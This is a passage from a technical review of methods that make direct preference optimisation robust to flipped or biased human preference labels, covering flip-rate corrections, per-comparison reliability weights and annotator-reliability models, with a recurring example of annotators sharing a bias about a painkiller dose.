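An older group of methods corrects for wrong labels without asking what caused them. Most of these methods modify direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that chance flips every label with the same known probability ε, which is below one half. They replace the usual loss with

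[(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded choice − ε × loss for the opposite choice] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over possible flips, this loss equals the one that clean labels would have given, because the terms for the wrong choice cancel and the coefficients for the true choice add up to [(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε), which is 1. On any single comparison, though, it may be further from the clean-label loss than the ordinary loss is. The method also needs more data, by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is about 1.6 when chance flips 10% of the labels and 25 when it flips 40%.

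Chowdhury and colleagues used a variant of DPO to train GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews after flipping 40% of the labels at random. A separate sentiment model gave its reviews an average score of 0.99. Ordinary DPO also reached 0.99 when trained on clean labels, but only 0.88 when trained on the flipped ones.

This method assumes that errors favour neither output, instead of checking choices against a standard. When annotators share a bias, the correction makes the result worse. If 80% of them choose the wrong painkiller dose and the developer assumes a 10% flip rate, the formula treats some of the correct choices as accidents and raises the estimated share who really prefer the wrong dose to 87.5%. The wrong dose's lead grows from 1.39 points to 1.95. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning the flip rate, ε, by cross-validation, but held-out choices from the same annotators would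 contain the same bias.

### Flip rates that vary between comparisons

Several newer losses drop the assumption of a single flip rate. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, the probability of the recorded choice is

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p),

where p is the Bradley-Terry probability of that choice and ε now differs between comparisons. A logistic regression estimates ε from the outputs' length, how predictable the model finds their text, and how far apart it scores them. If ε is above one half, training reverses the label, which Horter's β can never do. With 40% of labels flipped in UltraFeedback, a small model trained this way ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, against 51.9% for ordinary DPO.

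Those flips came from the same kind of formula that the method fits, so the test favoured the method. The assumption is that annotators begin with a true preference, which something then corrupts at a rate that these features predict. The features don't depend on which output the annotator chose. For example, the regression uses the size of the difference in length, not which output was longer. It can represent annotators who make more mistakes on long texts, but not annotators who lean towards the longer text.

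Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, estimate a separate reliability w for every comparison, which corresponds to 1 − ε. Training uses the label as given when w is 1, ignores it when w is one half, and reverses it when w is 0. The estimate depends on how strongly the model's prediction contradicts the annotator's choice. *PLC-DPO* (2026) similarly uses the model's margin to classify a label as clean, flipped or a tie.

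A single choice reveals little about its own reliability. Luo and colleagues proved that even someone who knew the true margin d, and considered a flip as likely as not, would misjudge whether the label had been flipped with probability

1 / (1 + e^|d|).

When 80% of people prefer the same output in a pair, this is 20%. When people are equally divided, it is 50%, no better than guessing.

They also point out that reversing every label and replacing every w with 1 − w fits the data equally well. Their method chooses between the two solutions by adding a penalty for each comparison it treats as unreliable, and so assumes that most labels are right. This assumption can fail when annotators share a bias. On the painkiller question, the model would learn from the majority to favour the wrong dose, and the comparisons that contradicted it would be correct. Luo and colleagues note that even a minority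 of errors can mislead the method if they are tied to a feature of the outputs, because these errors pull the initial model in the wrong direction and the later corrections stay near it.

In their simulations, when errors were tied to a feature, the angle between the learned and true directions of preference was 0.566. That is only slightly better than ordinary DPO's 0.591 and far from the 0.153 possible with true labels.

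A language model did much better with random flips. Luo and colleagues flipped 10 to 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback, and a reward model still scored their policy's answers above those of a DPO policy trained on clean labels 53 to 55% of the time. But only a quarter to a half of the comparisons that their method flagged as unreliable had been flipped. In the same tests, *PLC-DPO* achieved almost the same results while spreading its corrections evenly over right and wrong labels. A method can apparently withstand random flips without finding them, so success on such tests is poor evidence that it can find annotators' mistakes.

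Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, assume instead that a sound preference between two answers should hold when the prompt is reworded. They translate the prompt into Chinese and back, and learn weights for the training comparisons that keep the model's predictions stable. This may catch labels that depend on how the prompt happens to be phrased, but it would probably miss a bias toward confident answers, because the answers do not change.

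A method that makes the wrong assumption about label errors can do worse than one that makes none. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels to favour shorter answers. When it flipped 20% or more of them, Dr. DPO, an established method for noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO.

### Predicting when annotators are unreliable

Other researchers model the annotators instead of the labels. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, the algorithm estimates each crowdworker's competence along with the scores of the items they compare. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* combines estimates of annotators' reliability with a preference for comparisons on which they agree. Such methods can identify people who answer at random. But because they rely on agreement rather than known correct answers, the few annotators who noticed the wrong dose would look unreliable.

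Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024), in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, adjust the Bradley-Terry model for how well an annotator's feedback should match their true values, given what they know and can judge. In a setting where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting reward models gave more weight to qualities such as factual accuracy than existing methods did. According to Horter and colleagues, the adjustment uses signs of difficulty such as clicks, time spent or a model's prediction. This assumes that someone can tell in advance where annotators will struggle, which is a weaker assumption than that someone knows which answer is right. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* takes a related approach by modelling what evaluators believe an AI has done, and sets out when their feedback is still ambiguous.

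Horter and colleagues object that basing the weight on the situation alone also reduces it for annotators who resisted the bias. On BRU, they tested a version of their method in which β depended only on the question, so both choices got the same value. Accuracy was 9.4%, nearly the same as with β fixed at 1.

The two results are compatible. In Horter's data, biased choices outnumbered sound ones on every question, so there were no reliable questions to learn from. In a more varied dataset, annotators might judge accuracy well on short, familiar answers and badly on long, technical ones. Giving the technical comparisons a low β would let the reward model learn the weight on accuracy mainly from the easy ones, and it could then apply that weight to the technical ones. This works only if what the model learns about recognising accuracy in simple answers generalises to technical ones.
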